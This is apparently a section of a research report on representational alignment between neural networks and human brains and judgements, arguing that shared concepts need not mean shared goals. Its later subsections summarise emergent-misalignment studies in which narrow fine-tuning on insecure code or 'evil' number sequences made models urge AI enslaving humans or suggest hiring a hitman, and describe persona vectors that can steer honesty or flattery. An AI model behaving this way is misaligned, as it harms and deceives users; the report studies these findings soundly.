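All the comparisons with brain recordings in this section used models whose weights are public. Encoding models, RSA and CKA need activations, which users of closed models don't receive. The largest language model here is the 175-billion-parameter version of OPT, which is far from the best available. Recent studies often use much smaller models. For example, Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026), in *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, analysed existing recordings of seven people in conversation using Japanese versions of Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS, with 8 to 21 billion parameters.

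The companies that build closed models have the activations and could run the same tests. Outside researchers can only extrapolate from open models to estimate how brain-like the leading closed models of 2026 are, and the trends in the table do not agree well enough to support such an extrapolation. Behavioural measures need only a model's answers, so Athreya and Malladi could include closed models in their comparison of errors.

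## Whether closer representations make behaviour more human-like

Most of the comparisons so far used existing networks without modifying them. If the more human-like networks also generalise better, another difference between them, such as their training data, may be the reason. To find out whether the representations themselves matter, researchers have to make one network's representations more or less human-like and then test how its behaviour changes.

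### Training networks on imitated human judgements

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind. It starts from the premise that vision models represent differences between similar things, such as breeds of dog, better than broad relations. People group dogs with fish because both are animals, but a network may place a lizard near plants because of its colour and texture.

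Collecting enough human judgements to correct this would be very expensive, so the researchers built a model to imitate them. They call the method AligNet, and it has three steps:

1. They fitted a teacher to people's odd-one-out choices from THINGS. The teacher was SigLIP-So400m, a vision model trained to match images with captions. A linear transformation of its activations raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the human ceiling.
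2. They had the teacher judge new pictures. They used its transformed activations to sort about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into clusters, then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, they recorded how probable the teacher considered each possible answer.
3. They trained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities. The students included image classifiers, self-supervised networks and models trained with captions. A penalty kept each student's weights close to their original values, so that it would not lose the fine distinctions it had already learned.

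The probabilities matter because people find some triplets much harder than others. THINGS records only choices, so the researchers used a statistical model of those choices to estimate how uncertain people were about each triplet, and fitted the teacher to the estimates.

In step 3, a student minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's:

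divergence = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the teacher's probability that a given pair is the most similar, q is the student's, and the sum covers the three pairs in a triplet. Suppose the pictures are the dog on a lawn, the cat on a sofa and the car on a lawn. The teacher gives dog-cat a probability of 0.8 and the other two pairs 0.1 each. A student that relies on background gives dog-car 0.7, dog-cat 0.2 and cat-car 0.1, for a divergence of 0.91 (using natural logarithms). If training lowers dog-car to 0.2 and raises dog-cat to 0.7, the divergence falls to 0.04.

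A student might become more human-like just by copying a better network, even one not fitted to human choices. The researchers therefore also trained students on the original teacher, without the transformation. The table shows the results for ViT-B, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures. The first row gives its agreement with people's choices, and the others give its correlation with human similarity judgements.

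| Human data | Before training | After copying the original teacher | After copying the human-fitted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out choices, THINGS | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| Arranging pictures by similarity | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Rating pairs from varied categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Rating pairs within one category | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

On THINGS, copying accounts for about half of the improvement and the human data for the rest. Within a single category, such as fruit or furniture, the human data added almost nothing, probably because most THINGS triplets contain three very different objects and so carry little information about how people compare two kinds of chair. For DINOv2, a stronger, self-supervised student, the human data accounts for the whole gain. Its score on THINGS went from 51.2% to 49.5% with the original teacher and to 62.1% with the human-fitted one.

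The researchers also collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. On triplets of broadly different things, the seven student networks matched the majority choice 35% to 57% of the time before training and 66% to 69% afterwards. A single person matched the majority of the other participants 62% of the time. The networks' higher scores don't mean they are more human than people, because the score measures how well a model predicts the most popular answer, and any one person will sometimes disagree with the majority.

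The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. Its correlations with people's response times on these triplets were below 0.2 before training and roughly 0.4 to 0.5 afterwards. The networks were not trained on response times, although the teacher's fitting did include estimates of human uncertainty.

### Better generalisation

The aligned networks also did better on tasks that didn't involve judging similarity. Given one labelled example per category and tested on ten image datasets, they were more accurate than before in 32 of 40 comparisons. DINOv2's accuracy on photographs of pets was 2.7 times as high after alignment.

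Another set of four tests, BREEDS, changes the kinds of object within a category between training and testing. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. Alignment helped every network on all four tests. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5.

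The gains were much smaller on images that are hard to make out, averaging 1.8 points on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions and 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The SigLIP models became slightly worse on both. The method seems to help networks group related things, but to do little to help them recognise objects in degraded pictures.

Copying a stronger network probably does not explain all of this benefit. The teacher also improved on BREEDS when the researchers trained it on its own human-fitted judgements, with no stronger network to copy. Some of the benefit could still come from the extra training in grouping pictures.

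All these generalisation tests measure accuracy. As the comparisons of errors showed, an accurate network can still make different mistakes from people, so these gains do not show that the aligned networks behave more like people.

### Tuning speech models on brain recordings

Brain recordings can replace similarity judgements. In brain-tuning, researchers train a network further so that its activations predict people's brain activity. This changes the network as well as the regression that maps its activations to brain activity.

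In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) fine-tuned two self-supervised speech models, Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, to predict fMRI recordings of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. For each person, they added an output layer that predicted the scans from the model's activations, and trained it together with the model's 12 transformer layers. They kept two of the 27 stories for testing.

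In the original models, the upper-middle layers best predicted the brain areas that process meaning, and the last layers did little better than the first. After brain-tuning, the last layers predicted these areas best. Predictions for the primary auditory cortex, an earlier stage of processing, changed little overall but became worse in the later layers. The order of the layers therefore became more like the order of processing in the brain, from sound to language.

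Moussa and Toneva trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations to see whether tuning affected what the models could do. The tuned models were better at identifying phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and at telling apart three types of test sentence that differ phonetically. They were no better at recognising single spoken words, which the original models already did very well.

Moussa and Toneva describe the improved tasks as more semantic, but neither requires a model to process the meaning of a sentence. They also compared the tuned models only with the originals. Further training on several hours of stories might have helped even without the brain data, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from that data.

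### Training language models to predict the brain badly

If brain-like representations help a model process language, removing them should make it worse at doing so. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) tested this with small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. It used two sets of fMRI recordings, one of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and one of six people reading stories from a radio show.

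Each model trained on two tasks at once. The first was the usual task of predicting words in the stories. For the second, an added output layer learned to predict brain activity from the model's activations, while a "gradient reversal layer" flipped the sign of the corrections that passed back from it into the model. The output layer therefore got better at using any information about brain activity in the activations, while the model learned to remove that information.

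For comparison, Merlin and Toneva trained "brain-preserving" models the same way, except that they shuffled the brain scans so that the scans no longer matched the text. They compared a pair of models only if the misaligned model predicted brain activity significantly worse than the brain-preserving one and the two did not differ significantly at predicting words.

They then tested both on more than 200 datasets, using simple classifiers to check whether the activations contained information such as a word's part of speech or whether a verb agrees with its subject. Across all models and recordings, the brain-preserving models scored higher significantly more often. The difference was also significant for BERT and Llama separately, on both sets of recordings. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the radio stories, where the training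 had removed less of the match with the brain.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. Their controls rule out some other explanations. Both models in a pair processed the same text and went through the same adversarial procedure, so neither extra text nor the procedure alone can explain the gap between them.

But the two models also differ in how much information training removes. Suppose brain activity depends on how many words a person has just read and on what those words mean. Training a model against the real scans would remove information about both. Shuffled scans have no consistent relation to the text, so training the control model against them would remove little. The control would then do better on linguistic tests even if resembling a brain had no value in itself, because it would keep more of the information about words that the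 tests require.

This is plausible, since sentence length, position and fixed word vectors accounted for most of GPT2-XL's match with the brain in the Pereira recordings. A stricter control would train a model to discard something just as predictable from the text but unrelated to the brain, and check whether its performance fell as much. Without that control, the experiment shows that some of the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for language tasks, but it cannot separate the effect of losing brain alignment from the effect of losing general information about language.

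Matching the models on word prediction is a limited control, because finding no significant difference does not show that two models are equal. The researchers also checked only held-out parts of the same stories, so damage might appear on other kinds of text. The size of the harm is unclear because the main results count how often one model beat the other, regardless of whether it won by one percentage point or twenty.

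Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the real scans better, without the reversal. These brain-tuned models beat the brain-preserving ones for every model and set of recordings. This comparison also mixes two differences, because only the brain-preserving models had gone through adversarial training. The brain-tuned models beat the original models in most cases.

### Learning a new rule from pictures

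Object recognition and sentence analysis are tasks with correct answers, so a model can improve at either without becoming more like a person. A more direct test is whether human-aligned representations help predict people's choices, including their mistakes.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, used two learning tasks. In one, 91 people saw 120 pictures and decided which of two dinosaurs would like each as a gift. In the other, 82 people chose between pairs of pictures to collect points. Nobody told them the rule, which depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related a picture was. No picture appeared twice, so people had to generalise from the start, and they did within a few trials.

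The researchers then had 86 sets of representations, nearly all from pretrained networks, learn the same rules. At each trial, they fitted a simple linear model to the network's activations for the pictures a person had already seen, used it to judge the next picture, and checked how well these judgements predicted the person's choice. They scored the predictions with McFadden's R²:

R² = 1 − (log loss of the model / log loss of random guessing)

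If a model typically gives a probability of 0.7 to the option the person chose, its log loss is 0.36 per choice. Random guessing between two options has a log loss of 0.69, so R² is 0.48.

All but one of the 86 predicted people's choices better than chance, and versions of CLIP did best. Demircan and colleagues also compared three sets of human-aligned networks with their unaligned counterparts:

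- Harmonization trains classifiers to rely on the parts of an image that people find important.
- DreamSim adjusts networks to match people's similarity judgements about synthetic images.
- gLocal, a predecessor of AligNet, transforms a network's activations to fit the THINGS choices while keeping similar pictures close together.

None of the alignment methods consistently made people's choices easier to predict. Harmonization and gLocal improved predictions for some networks but not others, and DreamSim made them worse. Harmonization and gLocal did raise the networks' accuracy on average, so aligned representations made the rules easier to learn but did not reliably reproduce the way people learned them.

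The result for gLocal is the most surprising because the hidden rules came from dimensions that other researchers had derived from THINGS choices, the same kind of data used to fit gLocal, which gave it an advantage. The effect may be weak because the linear model can already give more weight to the features that matter for a rule. If alignment mostly increases the weight of features that a network already has, it would help such a model less.

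Harmonization may have failed for a different reason. Networks that agreed more with people about which parts of an image are important tended to be worse at predicting choices in these tasks (a correlation of −0.48). Making a network more human-like in one respect can apparently make it less human-like in another. These results don't show whether AligNet's larger changes would carry over to learning tasks, because AligNet was not among the methods tested.

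### Why moderate alignment might be worst

More alignment may not always help, even when accuracy is the only aim. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. It found a U-shaped relationship, in which models with high or low alignment learned new categories from a few examples better than models in between.

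They had predicted this with an argument from information theory. Suppose Ana sees a new animal and describes it to Ben only by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog than a fish?" Ben uses each answer to work out where the animal belongs in his own representation. If he and Ana would give opposite answers to a fraction ε of such questions, the information he gets from each answer, in bits, is:

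C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of answers he needs is proportional to 1/C:

| Answers on which they differ | Information per answer | Answers needed, compared with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 time as many |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 times |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 8.4 times |
| 50% | 0 bits | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 times |

Ana's answers are no more use to Ben than coin tosses when 50% of them are "wrong", but they become useful again at 90%, provided Ben knows the rate is that high and reverses them. A label works like a set of such answers, so a network with very low alignment could also learn from few labels.

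The data fit the predicted shape. This table shows accuracy for the five models with the highest alignment, the five closest to the average and the five with the lowest, using the correlation between human and model similarities as the measure:

| Test | Highest | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
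| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

It is less clear that the theory explains the data. In the theory, low alignment means disagreeing with people on more than half of all comparisons, so a network would have to make choices like placing a dog closer to a boat than to a wolf most of the time. A network whose similarities were unrelated to people's would disagree on only about half. It seems unlikely that many trained networks disagree with people more often than that. The statistical test also measured how far each model was from the average alignment of the 491 models, so it did not check whether performance was lowest at 50% agreement.

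A simpler explanation is that some networks contain good features but weight them differently from people. Their raw similarities would differ from people's, as CLIP's did in the odd-one-out task before the linear transformation. They could still do well on a few-shot test, because it fits a new classifier on top of the network, which can reweight the features. Models from the same family also cluster together. The BEiT vision transformers, for example, all had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so a few such families could produce much of the left side of the U.

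The comparison is also only a correlation between existing models, and a fairly weak one for robustness. After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, distance from average alignment correlated at 0.11 to 0.24 with accuracy on the three harder image sets, explaining at most 6% of the variation. For learning from a single example per category, alignment explained about 20% of the variation. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs people had judged.

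Sucholutsky and Griffiths infer that high alignment is often sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary, and that raising a network's alignment to a moderate level could do harm. AligNet does not contradict this, because it raised ViT-B's correlation with human similarity judgements from almost zero to about 0.7. Testing whether moderate alignment does harm would require training the same network to many levels of alignment and measuring its performance at each level.

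### Which behaviours change

Alignment changes similarity judgements more reliably than any other behaviour. Networks fitted to one set of human judgements also matched people better on others, including some collected with different methods. Learning from few examples and recognising unfamiliar members of a category often improve as well, at least in vision models. For language and speech models, the gains are in what simple classifiers can decode from the activations, which is only indirect evidence of what the model would write or say. The evidence that alignment makes a network learn or choose as people do is much weaker.

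None of these studies measured what a model pursues. In nearly all the tests, the researchers set a question and scored the answer. The points task comes closest, because people had to choose pictures to earn points. But the networks only supplied activations, which a separate linear model used to estimate how many points each picture was worth. Those activations could have supported an excellent estimate of the reward even if the network had no tendency to seek it.

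## Why similar representations need not mean similar goals

Some people expect that a network which represents the world as we do will also want what we want. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Networks trained on human data form human-like concepts.
2. A network with human-like concepts extends a training signal to new situations as a person would.
3. A signal extended in that way picks out the goal the developers intended.
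4. Therefore, the network will pursue that goal.

The odd-one-out studies found that vision and language models group concrete objects much as people do, though the models often rely on different properties to do so. But the goals that people most want an AI system to share involve fairness, consent and harm, which the similarity studies barely cover.

### Extending a signal to new cases

The second premise has some direct support. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether an agent learns human values faster and more safely if it judges similarity as people do. In their example, a robot assistant steals candy and receives a penalty. Its owner would want it to avoid other kinds of theft too, without trying each one first.

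In their model, the agent predicts how people will rate a new action from their ratings of the actions it has already tried. In the simplest case, with two tried actions rated y₁ and y₂, the prediction is:

ŷ = s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + t)

Here s is the similarity between the new action and each of the two tried actions, and t is the similarity between those two. Suppose people rate actions from 0 to 100, and y is the rating minus 50. They rate stealing candy 20 and taking a neighbour's newspaper 30, so y₁ is −30 and y₂ is −20. If t is 0.5, an agent that gives stealing a bicycle a similarity of 0.6 to each of these acts predicts 0.6 × (−50) / 1.5 = −20, which is a rating of 30. An agent that gives it a similarity of only 0.1 predicts a rating of about 47, so it has little reason to avoid stealing the bicycle.

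To test this with human data, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions and had people rate their morality and their similarity to one another. The agents took their similarities from 16 models that turn text into vectors and from four GPT models prompted to rate similarity. Each agent learned from 25 of the actions over 1,000 steps, choosing from ten at a time and receiving people's morality rating of its choice as the reward. It then had to choose among the other 25 without further learning.

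In this second phase, agents with more human-like similarities chose actions that people rated as more moral, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The correlation was 0.53 for compassion and 0.35 for fairness. Human-like similarities did not help agents learn how difficult an action is, perhaps because difficulty varies from person to person. They were also not the best choice when the reward was the number of characters in the description. Their advantage therefore seems specific to the kinds of judgement that people share.

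The evidence on safety is weaker. While learning, agents with more human-like similarities earned higher average rewards but took slightly more actions that people rated as immoral (a correlation of 0.14). Nine chat models also did the task in text. Their representational alignment correlated only weakly with reward (0.1) and with the number of immoral actions (−0.16). Wynn and colleagues attribute these weak correlations to a ceiling effect, since most models averaged less than one immoral action.

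The second premise therefore seems plausible, at least for ratings of short descriptions. But every agent in the study received people's ratings as its reward. Reversing the sign of every rating in the formula reverses the sign of every prediction. If someone rewarded the first agent for doing what people condemn, it would predict a score of 70 for stealing the bicycle, and its human-like similarities would help it generalise in the wrong direction. Wynn and colleagues describe representational alignment as helpful but not sufficient for value alignment.

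### What the signal leaves open

Even a correct signal can fit more than one goal. Suppose a network represents each answer it could give a user by two human-like features, how much the answer helps the user and how much it pleases them. During training, the two always go together:

| Answer | Helps | Pleases | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Vague explanation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
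| Insult | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A network that scores actions only by how much they help the user predicts all three rewards perfectly, and so does one that scores them only by how much they please the user. Later, the network has to choose between correcting the user's mistake (helps 2, pleases −1) and flattering them (helps −1, pleases 2). The first network corrects the mistake and the second flatters the user. Human-like concepts do not determine which network the training will produce, because people have concepts of both helping and pleasing. Developers could add training examples in which helping and pleasing conflict, but only for the conflicts they think of.

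Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer a person's goal from their actions by finding the reward function, a score for each outcome, that would best explain their choices. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a single score loses the hierarchical structure of human values. For example, Ana and Ben both cycle to work instead of driving, Ana to save money and Ben to avoid polluting. A high score for cycling and a low one for driving describe them both. But if their employer starts paying for petrol, Ana may drive while Ben goes on cycling.

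The observer can also infer the wrong goal by misjudging how a person understands the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes this person knows it is a bike lane might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

In their main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes she can reach the bakery only by cutting through an unlocked building, which she believes is locked. Suppose an observer sees her make three trips. On the first, she has a clear route to both places and goes to the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is behind the unlocked building and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. If Alice picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, the probabilities of these three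 trips are:

| Alice prefers | Knows the building is unlocked | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the building considers only the "yes" rows and is 90% sure that she prefers fast food. An observer who starts with all four rows equally likely gives the bakery a probability of 0.909 / 1.09, or 83%.

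Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes with shortcuts. When the walker did not know about the shortcuts, an agent that inferred only preferences was confidently wrong, while one that inferred both preferences and concepts was right. One hundred people who watched replays of the routes also took the walker's knowledge into account, and their answers were much closer to the second agent's.

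The paper also derives a limit on how much performance an observer can lose by ignoring the walker's concepts. The limit is proportional to γ / (1 − γ)², where γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. This expression equals 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so in the worst case the observer loses far more performance in tasks that require planning a long way ahead.

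This is a good argument that a system needs to understand people's concepts to learn their values. However, the successful observer doesn't share Alice's beliefs about the city. It knows that the building is unlocked and infers that she doesn't know this, an ability that similarity scores don't measure. Knowing what Alice wants also doesn't make an observer want her to have it. A friend could use this knowledge to show her the way through the building, and the fast-food chain could use it to decide where to open its next restaurant.

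### One encoder, two opposite goals

Suppose two agents have the same concepts. Both have found a wallet and use the same encoder, f, to represent each option as two numbers, the benefit to the wallet's owner and the effort involved. Agent A scores an option by w·f(x), where w is (2, −1), so it values the owner's benefit and dislikes effort. Agent B uses −w instead.

| Option | f(x) | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
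|---|---|---|---|
| Return the wallet | (2, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| Leave it | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Take the money | (−2, 1) | −5 | 5 |

Agent A returns the wallet and agent B takes the money, but their dissimilarity matrices are identical. In both matrices, leaving the wallet is at distance 2.24 from each of the other two options, and returning it is at distance 4 from taking the money. RSA, CKA and regression all score the two encoders as a perfect match, and the agents would also agree on every odd-one-out question that depends on f.

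Comparing the agents' final scores with the same measures would not reveal the difference either. Agent A's scores of 3, 0 and −5 differ from one another by 3, 5 and 8, and so do agent B's. CKA also ignores the change of sign, and a regression learns a weight of −1. The difference shows only when someone compares the scores directly or looks at what each agent chooses.

People can share concepts and want opposite things. Two chess players of similar strength see the same threats and weaknesses on the board, but whatever is good for one is bad for the other. Their shared understanding helps each thwart the other's plans. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that anyone trying to resolve a disagreement has to consider whether people represent the issue differently as well as whether their opinions diverge.

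In principle, a complete comparison of agents A and B's representations would include their goals, because goals have a physical basis. If the agents had brains, some of their neurons would presumably respond differently to the thought of taking the money. But most studies in this field show people pictures or play them stories, and do not record what happens when they choose between things they care about. Even with recordings of such choices, a regression could fit both agents equally well by reversing the signs of its weights for one of them.

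The example shows that human-like representations are compatible with opposite goals, but not how often training produces such goals. Developers train chat models to give answers that people approve of, which is probably why the models that Wynn and colleagues tested took so few immoral actions. If so, the models behaved well because of their training signal, and a different signal could have produced different behaviour from similar representations.

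### A shift that leaves the scores unchanged

A network's behaviour can also change without any change in its similarity scores at a given layer. Suppose someone adds the same vector, c, to the layer's activations for every stimulus. The difference between any two stimuli stays the same:

(f(x) + c) − (f(y) + c) = f(x) − f(y)

Adding the same vector c to every activation pattern does not change the Euclidean distances between patterns, or an RSA score based on those distances. Centred CKA removes c by subtracting each unit's mean, and a regression can absorb c into its intercept. An RSA score based on correlation distance (1 − r) can change, because correlations between patterns depend on each unit's zero point.

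To see how this could affect a choice, suppose that a new agent's later layers prefer options whose first number is close to 2. The score is −|a − 2|, where a is the first number in f(x). The vector c is (4, 0), so it adds 4 to the first number:

| Option | a | Score | a after the shift | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the wallet | 2 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Leave it | 0 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
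| Take the money | −2 | −4 | 2 | 0 |

The agent now takes the money instead of returning the wallet. Adding the constant vector c changes its choice because the score is not a simple weighted sum. If it were, c would add the same amount to every option and leave the ranking unchanged. The layers of real networks are not simple weighted sums either, so adding a constant vector can change what they do. It can also change the geometry of later layers, which a study comparing every layer might detect.

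Researchers use a technique much like this to control language models. A persona vector, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. They collect the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it does not, and subtract one average from the other:

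v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

To steer the model, the researchers replace each activation h with h + αv as it writes. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. They can also monitor the trait by checking how far the activations move along v. The textbook describes later work that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of five personality dimensions, and combined them to control several traits at once.

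With a fixed α, steering adds the same vector to the chosen layer's activations for every sentence. For a fixed set of sentences, Euclidean RSA, centred CKA and regression with an intercept would therefore give that layer the same score with and without steering, even if the model became much more inclined to flatter its users. A trait is not necessarily a goal, but a consistent tendency to flatter or deceive would affect what the model's choices bring about, and this report defines goals in those terms.

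Some researchers hope to use directions in a model's representations for value alignment. Muttenthaler and colleagues discuss work by Zou and colleagues (2023), who looked for directions related to honesty and manipulated them to make the model more honest. This is a benefit of a model having a concept that people recognise. But anyone who can make the model more honest by adding a direction can presumably make it less honest by subtracting it.

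### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Training can change a model's behavior as broadly as deliberate steering does, even when nobody intends it to. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

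The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was fed up with her husband consider hiring a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

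The result does not seem to come from the code alone. When the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching purposes, the same code did not lead to similar misalignment. Neither did training on secure code, or training a model to comply with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the assistant appears to have. They also produced misalignment without code, by training GPT-4o on number sequences from a model that had been instructed to be evil. The sequences contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, especially when a question had a similar format to the training examples.

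If intent is what matters, this is a problem for the hopeful argument. A person who saw an assistant secretly putting flaws into users' code would also suspect it of giving bad advice about other things. The fine-tuned model may have generalised in a similar way, using a human-like concept of a malicious assistant. The second premise would then be correct, but human-like generalisation would have spread the bad behaviour instead of containing it.

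Human text contains many malicious characters, and a model needs to represent them to predict what they will say. A base model, which had learned only to predict text, also became misaligned when Betley and colleagues trained it on insecure code. It gave misaligned answers more often than a model already trained to follow instructions, although they could compare the two only by framing the questions as coding tasks.

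These experiments are better evidence about how models behave than about what goals they have. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. Even GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers only about half the time, which is different from consistently pursuing a harmful goal. Still, the experiments show that training on one narrow task can make a model much less aligned with people's values.

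### How small the internal change can be

The training involved can be modest. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) made models misaligned by training them once through 4,100 examples, which took between 20 and 75 minutes on a single processor. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while the smallest LoRA addition, with a rank of 1, adjusts only 8,000. A rank-1 addition changes the matrix's output like this:

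change = b(a·x)

The vectors a and b are learned, and x is the input. The change is always along b, and only its size depends on the input. If a·x is similar for every input, the result is almost the same as adding a constant vector.

The smallest additions may cause the most misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with additions of rank 1 to 64. As the rank rose, the share of misaligned answers among the model's coherent prose answers fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. Training all the weights produced no broad misalignment. One interpretation in the paper is that a low-rank addition has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so training strengthens a "misalignment persona" that the model already has. On this view, a higher rank leaves room to learn the skill separately. The figure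 for rank 64 is less certain because only about 12% of the answers were in prose, compared with about 80% at the lowest rank.

A small change to the weights can still have a large effect on activations, so it helps to measure the activations too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts were moderately to highly similar between training and evaluation prompts. This suggests that fine-tuning moved the representations of different questions in partly the same direction, as adding a persona vector would. The activations before fine-tuning also helped predict which questions the model would later answer badly.

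To connect these findings with representational alignment, researchers would have to measure how closely a model's representations match people's before and after it becomes misaligned. Betley and colleagues measured misalignment rates in what the models wrote, and Zhang and colleagues compared a model's activations with its own earlier ones, without human data.

If fine-tuning shifts every representation in much the same way, Euclidean RSA and CKA scores should hardly change. Instruction tuning is a rough precedent, since it greatly changes how a model responds to people but raised RSA scores only slightly in the study by Ren and colleagues. It still seems worth testing whether alignment scores fall sharply when a model becomes misaligned, because if they do, they could be a useful warning sign.

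### What shared concepts can contribute

The best case for the relevance of representational alignment is that shared concepts are necessary for shared values, though they may not be sufficient. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. This may be too strong for simple systems, since a thermostat keeps a room comfortable without any concept of comfort. The claim is more plausible for a general assistant that people ask to be fair or to avoid causing harm, because the assistant has to apply those ideas in situations its developers never considered.

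The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis as a reason to expect shared concepts. According to the hypothesis, the world can be summarised in certain natural ways, and most systems that learn about it will end up using the same summaries. For example, a container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on its surroundings. The idea resembles the Platonic representation hypothesis, but it applies to almost any kind of mind, not only to neural networks as they grow and improve.

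If the hypothesis is correct, it would make one part of value alignment easier, namely finding the right concept inside a system, which is known as ontology identification. Developers who want a system to protect people's health, for example, need something in its model of the world that corresponds to health. This should be easier to find if the system's concepts resemble ours. If its concepts were completely alien, there might be nothing suitable for the goal to refer to.

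Similarities between networks and people are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the networks learned from pictures and text that people produced. Comparisons between human cultures give mixed results. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Thompson and colleagues compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages. Words for numbers and family relationships had similar neighbours in different languages, but words for natural kinds and common actions matched much less well. This is some evidence against the hypothesis, since one might most expect categories to come from the world itself for natural kinds such as animals and plants. However, people can use words differently and still recognise the same things.

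A network could have many human-like concepts alongside others that people lack, and its goals might depend on the unfamiliar ones. Even if the network and people shared every concept, their goals could still differ, because the same concept can serve opposite goals. For example, a doctor and a poisoner both need an accurate concept of health.

Alignment researchers also disagree about whether the brain-prediction studies are relevant. In one online forum exchange, a sceptic who had skimmed the abstracts of several such papers thought they showed only that a language model's activations can roughly model brain activity. The sceptic wanted evidence that a model represents a particular concept very well and that the concept matters for alignment. The researcher who had shared the papers agreed that they were not very relevant in themselves and said they were mainly examples of method. Similar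 studies could examine more relevant abilities, such as understanding emotions, and the researcher had a project on moral reasoning.

The sceptic seems right about most of the existing evidence, since simple properties of the text can explain much of how well language models predict brain activity. Studies of moral reasoning would at least partly address the concern about relevance, but they would still measure how a system represents moral questions rather than its goals.

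The sceptic also said that a fit close enough to reconstruct the brain's activity from the model's, or the reverse, without losing any function would be interesting. Such a fit would be far stronger evidence of shared concepts than any current brain score. But agents A and B would also pass this test, because they could swap encoders and each would still make the same choice about the wallet as before.
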